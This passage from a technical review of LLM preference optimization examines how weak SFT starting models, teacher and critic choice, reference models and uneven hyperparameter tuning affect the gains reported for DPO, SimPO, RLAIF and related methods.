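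Meng and colleagues tested nine methods, most of them relatives of DPO. For Mistral, eight of the nine gained more length-controlled points from the Instruct start than from the weaker one, and the average gain rose from 5.6 to 8.3 points. For Llama-3, the average barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.5, but gains varied more on the Instruct model, where they ranged from 0.9 to 18.7 points, than on the UltraChat model, where they ranged from 4.6 to 15.8. So the weak Llama-3 start didn't inflate the average gain, but it made poor methods look more competitive than they were on the better model.

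The ranking at the top was stable by this measure. SimPO came first in all four settings, and DPO and R-DPO, a DPO variant that penalizes length, took the next two places. Arena-Hard rankings were less stable. DPO came second of nine on the UltraChat version of Mistral and seventh on Mistral Instruct. CPO, which combines a preference loss with an SFT loss, came first on Mistral Instruct, with answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard also shrank with better starting models, falling from 7.5 points to 1.2 on Llama-3, and was only 0.2 on Gemma.

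### What changed along with the starting model

The UltraChat models trained on UltraFeedback's pairs, which GPT-4 scored. The Instruct models trained on pairs of their own answers, the best and worst of five as ranked by the reward model PairRM. The Instruct setting has better starting models, nearly on-policy data and a different judge, and any of these could change the gain. Meng and colleagues attribute the better results in this setting to the starting models and to the quality of the pairs those models produced.

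On-policy data probably helps strong models. Mistral AI's report on its small models, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes an online version of DPO in which the model being trained writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the better one. This method did significantly better on human preference than both SFT and offline DPO. If the same holds for Meng and colleagues' Instruct models, they would have gained less from training on UltraFeedback's original pairs, and the weak starting models would have compared more favorably.

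The choice of judge matters too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) controls for this by relabeling UltraFeedback's answers with PairRM, so that both kinds of pairs reflect the same preferences. Meng and colleagues later kept Llama-3-8B Instruct as the starting model but ranked its answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. All nine methods improved, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, which increased its gain from 18.7 to 27.7 points. They also retuned SimPO's settings for this run, so the reward model may not account for the whole increase. Still, nine points is about three times the difference between SimPO's gains on the two Llama-3 starting models.

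Gemma was also trained on pairs ranked by ArmoRM, so its fairest comparison is with this second Llama-3 run. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 Instruct started at 26.0% and gained 27.7 points (1.19 in log-odds), while Gemma started at 51.1% and gained 21.3 points (0.92). The stronger starting model gained less on this benchmark, though it gained slightly more on Arena-Hard. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the starting score.

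Meng and colleagues concluded from the ArmoRM run that algorithms perform more alike when the starting model is strong and the data is good. Some measures support this, such as the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, on which DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5%. But SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

The Instruct models may also have already been through RLHF, in which case the experiment measures what a second round of preference training adds. A small gain could then mean that the earlier round had already produced the improvement such training can give, and a well-made SFT model with the same starting score might gain more.

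SimPO's gain on Llama-3 Instruct, a strong starting model, also depended on the learning rate. At the three rates the researchers tried, it gained 12.8, 18.6 and 27.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. The largest gain came at the highest rate, where accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At the lowest rate, accuracy was 77.9%. Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 score, by contrast, hardly changed with the learning rate, and its math accuracy held up. Gemma also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after SimPO, so people as well as the judge model preferred its answers.

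### The same preference data for weak and strong models

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, starting from both UltraChat SFT versions and the official Instruct versions. They used UltraFeedback pairs for every starting model, so on-policy data does not confound the comparison.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 before and after DPO | Gain | Arena-Hard before and after DPO | Gain |
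|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, UltraChat SFT | 4.2, 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.9, 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B Instruct | 5.3, 8.9 | 3.6 | 2.4, 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, UltraChat SFT | 11.5, 14.1 | 2.5 | 5.3, 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 30.7, 32.1 | 1.4 | 39.7, 39.3 | −0.4 |

DPO clearly improved the three weaker models on Arena-Hard but barely changed the strongest, Qwen2-7B Instruct. Results for that model were mixed, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as a decline. Its length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench score rose slightly, while its raw win rate and Arena-Hard score fell slightly.

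They suggest several explanations. The model had already been through extensive alignment training on high-quality data. That data may have included UltraFeedback, in which case DPO would have added little new information. DPO may also have damaged abilities the model already had.

Their own method makes it unlikely that the model had simply run out of headroom. Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO) first trains a small model with DPO. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it then measures how far DPO changed the small model's log-probability, and trains the large model to make a matching change:

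$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is zero when the large model's change, multiplied by $\gamma$, equals the small model's. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, the large model has to move further than the small one did. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with SimPO's margin.)

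Starting from the same Qwen2-7B Instruct model, WSPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 30.7% to 47.0% and the Arena-Hard score from 39.7% to 49.6%. Its signal came from Qwen2-1.5B Instruct, which DPO had raised by only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard. The 7B model evidently had plenty of room to improve, and a signal derived from UltraFeedback could improve it, so a poorly tuned DPO run is a more likely explanation for the small gain. In a separate dialogue experiment, Zhu and colleagues found DPO hard to tune and chose $\beta = 0.5$ after trying values from 0.1 to 5. Meng and colleagues searched only between 0.01 and 0.1. Larger values hold the model closer to its starting point, and Zhu and colleagues may have used a similarly high value here.

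WSPO's gains follow the same pattern as SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2-7B gained 15.2 points from the weak UltraChat start and 16.3 from the Instruct start, but in log-odds the UltraChat start gained more (1.03 versus 0.69). On Arena-Hard, the UltraChat start also gained more in points (23.7 versus 9.9). So for two quite different methods, applied to different models, whether the weak start appears to gain more in points depends largely on the benchmark.

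### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often reuse SimPO's starting models and copy many of its scores, so they add less independent evidence than one might expect from their number. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, tested RMiPO, which resembles SimPO but sets a different margin for each preference pair. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores for the four starting models, for DPO and for SimPO are identical to Meng and colleagues' scores, so only the rows for newer methods add evidence.

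In those rows, RMiPO gained 13.9 points starting from the UltraChat version of Mistral and 21.0 starting from Mistral Instruct. The corresponding gains on Llama-3 were 19.0 and 23.1. The log-odds gain was nearly the same for both Mistral models (1.14 and 1.09) but fell from 1.63 to 1.01 on Llama-3.

SimPO, RMiPO and three other recent methods scored within 1.4 points of each other on the UltraChat version of Mistral, a gap about the size of the noise. On Mistral Instruct they were spread over 6.0 points. Another recent method, β-DPO, trailed them in both settings. A researcher who used only the weak starting model would have found little reason to choose among the five. On Llama-3 the spread was about four points from either start, so a weak start doesn't always hide differences between methods.

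Li and colleagues, who proposed the length-controlled method LMPO, retrained SimPO on both Mistral models. They got length-controlled win rates of 17.7% for the UltraChat model and 29.7% for the Instruct model, compared with the original 21.5% and 32.1%. Measured from Meng and colleagues' starting scores, the gains are 9.3 and 12.6 points, or 0.85 and 0.72 in log-odds. Both gains are smaller than the original ones, but the Instruct model still gains more in points and the UltraChat model more in log-odds.

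A strong starting model can also increase a new method's lead over its comparison baseline. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed DPO's loss to put less weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It beat DPO by 6.5 length-controlled points on the stronger model, Llama-3 Instruct, but by only 1.9 on the weaker one, the UltraChat version of Mistral. The small lead on Mistral is due in large part to a good DPO baseline. Liu and colleagues used the Zephyr team's settings for DPO and report a score of 20.6%, while Meng and colleagues had reported 15.1%. Against that older figure, FocalPO's lead on Mistral would have been 7.4 points, slightly larger than its lead on Llama-3. The quality of the DPO baseline therefore affected this comparison more than the choice of starting model did.

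In one paper, whether DPO or SimPO scored higher depended on the starting model. Pang and colleagues tested the DPO and SimPO models released by Meng and colleagues on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. DPO led SimPO by 9.4% to 6.8% when both started from the UltraChat version of Llama-3, but SimPO led by 24.7% to 19.5% when both started from Llama-3 Instruct. SimPO had led in both settings under the original judge, so the reversal also depends on the judge.

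Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, uses DPO for pairs with clearly different scores and SFT for pairs with close scores. It beat DPO by 5.1 points when training started from the UltraChat model and by 9.9 points when it started from the Instruct model. In log-odds, the two leads are much closer to each other, at 0.49 and 0.54. Pang and colleagues did not report the untuned Instruct model's score in this comparison, so readers cannot calculate MixDPO's gain over that model.

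A newer pretrained model doesn't guarantee a strong start. Pang and colleagues' SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 0.2%, which DPO raised to 2.4%. Zhu and colleagues' UltraChat version of the older Qwen2-7B scored 11.5%. The judges differed, but a gap that large suggests a problem with the SFT run or the evaluation, in which case DPO's twelvefold improvement mostly reflects a broken baseline.

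SFT can also make a newer model worse before preference optimization begins. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another preference loss, reports MT-Bench scores for three small models before and after SFT. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 1.01 to 4.56 and Gemma-3-4B from 3.86 to 4.71, but Qwen3-4B fell from 5.95 to 5.40. A preference method that only restored Qwen3-4B to its original score would appear to gain about half a point over the SFT model. MT-Bench is too noisy for a half-point difference to be strong evidence, but reporting the pretrained model's score lets readers see that a gain may only be a recovery.

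### Pretrained models, harmlessness and truthfulness

Most of these experiments measure helpfulness. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) also measured harmlessness. It compared weak starting models that had been through no SFT (pretrained Mistral 7B and LLaMA-1) with instruction-tuned ones (Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna). The study used LoRA and QLoRA, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones fixed, and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

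SFT generally worked better than DPO on pretrained models, while DPO worked better on instruction-tuned ones. When trained on the helpfulness part of the BeaverTails dataset, the pretrained Mistral model won 7.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after SFT and 3.6% after DPO. Mistral Instruct won 8.1% after SFT and 15.3% after DPO. The order also reversed between the pretrained LLaMA-1 and the instruction-tuned Vicuna. But on the helpfulness part of another dataset, HH-RLHF, DPO beat SFT from all four starting models, so which method looks better can depend on both the starting model and the data.

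The harmlessness results show that a score alone is not enough to judge a starting model. The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text and scored the answers with a toxicity classifier, where a higher score means less toxic. The table shows the Mistral results after QLoRA training on the harmlessness part of each dataset.

| Starting model | Before | BeaverTails, SFT | BeaverTails, DPO | HH-RLHF, SFT | HH-RLHF, DPO |
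|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 1.26 | 1.86 | −3.70 | 0.88 | 3.20 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.27 | 1.98 | 3.52 | 0.53 | 2.66 |

The two models started with almost the same score, but DPO on BeaverTails made the pretrained model far more toxic and the Instruct model much less toxic. The researchers suspect that a pretrained model can't represent the reward well enough for DPO, which uses the model as its own reward model. With LoRA instead of QLoRA, the pretrained model ended at 0.64 rather than −3.70, still below its starting score.

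On HH-RLHF, DPO improved both models, and the pretrained one gained more. That gain looks less impressive because the pretrained model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.5% to 14.9%, and it won only 0.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Many of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data decline to respond, and a model that can no longer give useful answers may also produce little toxic text.

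Meng and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, are more consistent with weak starting models inflating gains. DPO raised the UltraChat version of Mistral from 40.4% to 53.1% but left Mistral Instruct, which started at 66.8%, almost unchanged. The UltraChat and Instruct versions of Llama-3 started much closer together, at 45.3% and 51.7%, and DPO raised them by similar amounts, 8.2 and 7.4 points.

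## Experiments that changed the supervised data and held the rest fixed

The Instruct models that Meng and colleagues tested differed from the UltraChat ones in much more than their SFT, so those results can't show how better SFT alone affects the gain. A cleaner experiment keeps the pretrained model and the prompts the same and changes only the source of the SFT answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) did this for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with DPO as the training method. Its six authors, three of whom had helped invent DPO, concluded that the improvements from the feedback stage were "virtually entirely due to" weak SFT answers.

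### Teachers and critics

In this kind of training, one outside model, the teacher, writes the SFT answers, and another, the critic, picks the better answer in each preference pair. Many open recipes, like Zephyr's, used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic, so GPT-4 influenced the training only at the DPO stage. If GPT-4 had also written the SFT answers, DPO might have improved the model less.

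Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose answers came from GPT-3.5. To vary the teacher, they had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts. The pretrained models included Llama 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek.

For the RLAIF pipeline, they first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the teacher's answers to only 10% of the prompts, because more SFT data had barely improved Llama 7B. For each remaining prompt, they sampled an answer from the SFT model, paired it with the teacher's answer and had the critic choose between them. They then trained the SFT model on these pairs with DPO. They compared this pipeline with plain SFT on a teacher's answers to all the prompts.

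They scored the models on the original AlpacaEval, against an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The critic from training also served as the judge, with the same instructions. This should have helped DPO, which trains directly on the preferences that the benchmark measures.

### What happened when the teacher improved

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude generally raised the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B improved much less with GPT-4 feedback. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, without a preference stage, matched or beat the GPT-4 feedback pipeline on every pretrained model. SFT on Claude's answers likewise matched or beat the pipeline that used Claude's feedback.

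When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the complete pipeline did little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers alone. When Claude filled both roles, Llama 7B did worse with the complete pipeline than with SFT on Claude's answers alone.

In the conference version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues start with a Mistral 7B model trained by SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. DPO raised its win rate by 14.4 points, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, raised it by at most 3.4. SFT on GPT-4's answers was about 20 points ahead, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that lead is over the starting model or the PPO model. Its lead over DPO is about 6 points if the comparison is with the starting model and about 9 if it is with the PPO model.

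DPO still produced a real gain of 14.4 points from preference pairs in which GPT-4 only chose between answers by GPT-3.5 and Mistral. But a researcher who can have GPT-4 compare answers can usually have it write them instead, which worked better on the same prompts. This may also cost less, because a critic has to process two answers as well as the prompt. A fair baseline for RLAIF is therefore SFT on answers written by the critic.

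However, SFT on better answers isn't always a substitute for DPO. When Tunstall and colleagues trained their model for an extra epoch of SFT on the winning UltraFeedback answers, it got worse, perhaps because those answers came from a mixture of models and were less consistent than answers from GPT-4 alone.

### Weak pretraining and weak SFT have opposite effects

Sharma and colleagues found that RLAIF beats SFT by a clear margin only if the pretrained model is strong enough and the critic is more capable than the teacher.

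A low starting score can therefore go with a large gain or a small one, depending on its cause. A model that starts low because a weak teacher produced its SFT data can still learn a lot from a stronger critic, but the same feedback may do little for a model whose pretraining was weak, such as Llama 7B.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) used UltraFeedback to train two SFT models with DPO. The models started with nearly the same score on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2: 7.6% for Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat, and 8.5% for Tulu 2, built on the older Llama-2-7B. At the best of several values of $\beta$, Mistral gained 8.7 points and Tulu 2 gained 2.0. Their SFT data also differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

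Llama 7B may have gained little in the RLAIF experiment simply because its own answers were too poor to make useful preference pairs. Sharma and colleagues checked this by training Llama 7B on pairs built from Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on pairs built from Llama's. The table gives the final win rates in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model trained with DPO | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
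|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 (1.8) | 47.6 (1.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 (1.6) | 71.1 (1.6) |

Training on Mistral's answers instead of Llama 7B's raised each model's score by 2.6 points, which is only about one standard error of the difference. Training Mistral instead of Llama 7B added 23.5 points with either set of pairs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's internal representations limit what it can learn from preferences, but these comparisons don't test that explanation.

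Two things also weaken the swap as a test. The table shows only final scores, and the model must have had some of the 23.5 points before DPO. If the pairs followed the paper's usual scheme, one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5 in both datasets, so the swap changed only the other answer.

### The bandit simulation

Why would imitation beat a method that directly optimizes the judge's preferences? Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a bandit problem, a toy setting with no prompts and only 100 possible actions. Each action stands for a possible answer and has a fixed true reward. The simulation runs as follows:

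1. The teacher mostly chooses actions around the 80th percentile of reward, and the weaker student mostly chooses actions around the 40th.
2. For SFT, the researchers draw 500,000 actions from the teacher and fit a model to them. It learns to choose each action about as often as the teacher does.
3. For RLAIF, they draw 500,000 pairs of actions from the student and label the preferred action in each pair using the true reward.
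4. They fit a reward function to these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. They calculate the best tuned model exactly from the formula behind DPO, with the student as the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$.

RLAIF improved the student, but the student's average reward stayed well below the SFT model's. The SFT model's choices varied more but centered on much better actions. The student had sampled almost no high-reward actions, so the preference data contained almost no good actions to reinforce.

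An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the student's spread. Suppose the reward rises by 0.02 with each step up the ranking, $\beta = 0.1$, and the student's choices follow a bell curve centered on action 40 with standard deviation $s$. If the learned reward is correct everywhere, the curve moves up by $0.02\,s^2/0.1 = 0.2\,s^2$ places, by the same algebra that gave $\Delta = s^2/\beta$ for normally distributed rewards.

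| Student's standard deviation | Average action after RLAIF | Times the student draws action 80 in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | about 13 |
| 15 | about 81 | about 760 |

Imitating the teacher gives an average of 80, so in this example RLAIF catches up only when the student's standard deviation is about 15. The narrow student also never draws action 80, so the fitted reward for that action is a guess. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ would push the student further, but Sharma and colleagues note that it would also make the student exploit errors in the learned reward. They expect that RLAIF can beat SFT if the student sometimes samples actions better than the teacher's.

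Later work on DPO supports the emphasis on good samples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found, in a simplified model, that frequent high-quality answers strengthen the training signal and speed up learning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that results depend mainly on the quality of the winning answers and much less on that of the losing ones.

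The simulation fits the pipeline with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, because neither answer in a pair was likely to reach GPT-4's level. It fits less well with GPT-4 as the teacher. Every pair then included a GPT-4 answer, so a lack of good examples can't explain why feedback added so little. More likely, the model had already learned from GPT-4's answers during SFT, and DPO mostly repeated that training.

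### How far the result reaches

Changing the teacher also changed the preference pairs, since each pair included the teacher's answer. Sharma and colleagues chose this scheme because it produced better models than the more usual practice of pairing two of the student's own answers. It gave RLAIF favorable conditions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. Separating the effect of SFT from that of the preference pairs would take a crossed design, in which models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 SFT both train on the same pairs.

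The choice of judge may have favored SFT. GPT-4 judged models that had learned to write like GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues note that language models tend to prefer their own outputs when judging. The repeat experiment with Claude has the same weakness because Claude was the teacher, critic and judge. The original AlpacaEval also did not correct for length.

A ceiling on the scores could explain only part of the lost gain. If Mistral's 71.1% in the swap table comes from the run that gained 14.4 points, its GPT-3.5 version started at about 57%, and SFT on GPT-4's answers reached at least about 77%. The same improvement in log-odds would still have added about 9 points to that 77%.

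Tuning may account for some of SFT's advantage over DPO. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, and they fixed $\beta$ at 0.05. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Mistral, which used different data and a different benchmark, $\beta = 0.05$ gave 13.3% and $\beta = 0.01$ gave 16.3%.

The preprint tested only DPO. The conference version added a PPO experiment with one pretrained model and five settings, and the results ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4. Sharma and colleagues expect that their limited computing budget held PPO back, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. All the pretrained models date from early 2024 or before.

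Another experiment casts some doubt on how much the critic's strength matters. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained OPT-1.3B, a small and old model, on feedback from three critics. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave nearly comparable results, although the largest has more than 60 times as many weights as the smallest. However, OPT-1.3B may be too weak to benefit from a better critic, in which case the result is compatible with the first of the two conditions.

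Sharma and colleagues explicitly did not extend their conclusion to human feedback, where the gains over SFT are well documented. People who write answers for a dataset may lack the time, motivation or knowledge to write excellent ones, but they can still recognize a detailed and helpful answer. Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. This makes people better critics than teachers, so human feedback meets the second condition without a mismatch between models. The resulting gain is also harder to replace with better SFT, because human writers may not be able to supply the better answers at scale.

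### Replacing only the reference model

DPO penalizes departure from the SFT model it starts from, and Meng and colleagues suspected this penalty may not help when that model is weak. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the starting weights and replacing only the reference model, which the penalty is measured against.

The two stronger references were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 20.6% and 34.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the best score across several values of $\beta$.

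| Starting model | Before DPO | Own reference | Mistral Instruct reference | Llama-3-70B reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraChat SFT | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 (Llama-2-7B) | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

With the Mistral Instruct reference, the gain on Mistral 7B grew from 8.7 to 12.7 points. The same reference left Tulu 2 slightly below its starting score, and the model broke down when $\beta$ was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, and that this compatibility probably comes from a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. Tulu 2 did best with a reference from its own Llama family, but it improved on the ordinary setup by only 0.7 points, which is too small to be strong evidence.

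The extra four points on Mistral may have come from copying the reference model. The tuned model scored almost exactly the same as the reference, and the best value of $\beta$ was 1.0, a hundred times the best value with the ordinary reference. Even at $\beta = 10$, the tuned model reached 18.7%. When $\beta$ is that large, a very small change relative to the reference satisfies the DPO loss, so training mainly moves the model's relative preferences between answers toward the reference's. The pattern was similar when the reference was a DPO-trained Mistral model that scored 16.2%, and the new model reached 16.8%.

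A weak reference model can therefore reduce DPO's gain. But a stronger reference model, like a stronger teacher, brings in knowledge from another model, so a paper that reported the resulting 12.7 points as DPO's gain would credit the method with some of that knowledge.

### Tests with newer teachers

In the closest later experiment, *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. It used five teachers to write the reasoning for SFT and kept both the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the reinforcement-learning stage the same. Fixed rules determined the reward by comparing the student's predictions with the court's decision and checking that the student's reasoning was complete and consistent. The scores below measure how close the predicted sentence is to the actual one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

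| Teacher | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.401 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.412 | 0.544 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.422 | 0.551 | 0.129 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.438 | 0.554 | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.449 | 0.558 | 0.109 |

From the weakest teacher to the strongest, the starting score rose by 0.048 and the gain fell by 0.022. This is the same direction as the earlier finding about GPT-4 as a teacher, but most of the gain remained. One plausible reason is that the rules check the student's own predictions against real judgments, so the quality of the reward doesn't depend on a critic being better than the teacher.

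Worse SFT data doesn't always increase the gain, even on this task. Kang and colleagues also had the default teacher write its reasoning under a looser prompt, which led it to start from the known verdict and then justify it. The starting score fell from 0.422 to 0.404, and the gain fell from 0.129 to 0.118.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested DPO with preference pairs that carried almost no new information. It trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to recognize paraphrases. The SFT target was the correct label, and each DPO pair only added that the correct label was preferred to the wrong one. DPO raised accuracy from 89.2% to 89.8% after three epochs of SFT, and from 89.9% to 90.1% after nine. The undertrained start gained about three times as much, but each setting had a single run and the second gain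 is close to sampling noise.

A stronger teacher also does not reliably produce better SFT, so researchers have to measure the student to know whether it is a strong starting model. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared three reasoning models as teachers on identical prompts, and the strongest, DeepSeek-R1-0528, produced the best student. But in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7 on the CL-bench test, while a mid-ranked teacher's student scored 22.8.

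Even the student's score can mislead. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which trains a model for telecommunications problems, applied the same reinforcement learning after SFT on one teacher's answers and after SFT on several teachers' answers.

| SFT data | TeleMath before and after | Gain | TeleLogs before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 72.0, 65.2 | −6.8 | 59.0, 72.9 | 13.9 |
| Several teachers | 68.0, 75.0 | 7.0 | 42.0, 75.0 | 33.0 |

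The model with several teachers started lower but finished higher on both tests. Regression to the mean or repair of a weak start could explain why it caught up, but not why it moved ahead. The more varied SFT data probably gave reinforcement learning a wider range of approaches to reinforce, which made this model a better starting point despite its lower score.

Preference data can also suit one SFT dataset better than another. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) applied DPO with the same mixed preference pairs to 7B models fine-tuned on different reasoning data. DPO made two models trained on a single kind of data worse and gave the model trained on the mixture some improvement. But the improved model scored below one of the single-dataset models before DPO, so a researcher who tested only the mixture would have reported a gain for DPO and missed the better SFT model.

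## Comparisons of methods under equal tuning

Even when two methods start from the same model, one can score higher because its settings were tuned more thoroughly. A learning rate or a value of $\beta$ that works well with one loss can work badly with another. Three large studies reduced this problem by running many methods from the same starting models with the same code. Two also tuned the settings for every method, while the third mostly used fixed settings.

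### Eight losses with a search for each

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight preference losses on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then on UltraFeedback preference pairs. For most losses, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with three or four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no adjustable $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate SFT stage and added $\beta$. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B that used only UltraFeedback, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%.

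In the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, searching over $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 8.3 points to 20.8%. The SFT model had scored 10.3%, so without the search ASFT would have appeared to gain about two points instead of 10.6.

The table shows how far apart the eight methods were at their best settings. Chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and math scores are average accuracies on six tests with automatically checked answers. The last column is the weakest method's gain divided by the strongest method's.

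| Model and task | SFT model | Weakest method | Strongest method | Weakest gain as share of strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarization | 35.6 | 87.2 | 92.6 | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 5.0 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 10.3 | 20.8 | 28.3 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 22.2 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, math | 24.0 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 77% |

In every row, the weakest method achieved more than half of the strongest method's gain. If a paper reported only the gain of one of these eight methods over the SFT model, each of the other seven could have produced most of that gain.

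On the summarization task, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of these comparisons, and seven of the eight methods raised its win rate above 90%. The weak starting model led to a large gain for every method. The methods may look more alike than they are because their win rates are all near the maximum. In log-odds, the strongest and weakest methods are 0.61 apart on this task, compared with 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B on chat.

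On the chat task, the weaker starting model gained less. DPO added 6.4 points to the 3B model's score and 16.6 points to that of the 8B model, which had started about five points higher. The gains are closer in log-odds, at 0.89 and 1.16, but the 3B model's gain is still smaller. The two models also differ in size, so the lower starting score may not be why the 3B model gained less.

On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems, SFT lowered the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 2.9% to 0.8%. All eight preference methods then improved on the SFT model, but none got above 1.3%. Each method looks successful when compared with the SFT model, but it recovered only part of the accuracy lost during SFT.

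The best settings varied a lot between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, while on Mistral 7B it did best at the lowest, which was less than a third as high. A researcher who copied the Llama settings to Mistral would have had a poorly tuned baseline. Six of the eight methods did best on Mistral at the lowest rate, so an even lower one might have worked better.

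DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral, both below Meng and colleagues' search range. With $\beta$ set to 0.003, DPO trailed SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

The search was not perfectly equal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried three learning rates for DPO but only one for SimPO. They also used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose settings and to report results, which favors a method with one lucky run. ORPO came first on the 8B model with 28.3%, but its three best runs averaged 25.7%, less than those of DPO, IPO and SimPO.

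### Varying the amount of SFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested how much SFT a starting model needs. They trained seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of the UltraChat data (2,079 to 207,865 conversations), then applied all eight methods to each version and to the pretrained model.

Every method did worse starting from the pretrained model than after SFT on all the data. Using 5% of the data for SFT instead of 3% more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score. With 5% to 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score.

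If a model trained on 10% of the data starts lower than the fully trained one but ends at about the same level, its gain is larger by the whole difference in starting scores. Too little SFT can inflate a gain in this way, but only up to a point. The fully trained model started at 10.3%, so even a starting score of zero would add at most about 10 points to the gain.

With 3% of the data or less, the gain shrinks instead, because the final score falls to less than half of what the method reaches with the full dataset, and the starting score cannot fall by as much. An undertrained SFT model can therefore make a method look better, but a model with almost no SFT makes it look worse.

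All these runs used the settings that had worked best after full SFT, so the versions with very little SFT might have done better with settings tuned for them. The experiment also varied only the amount of SFT data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of poor-quality answers.

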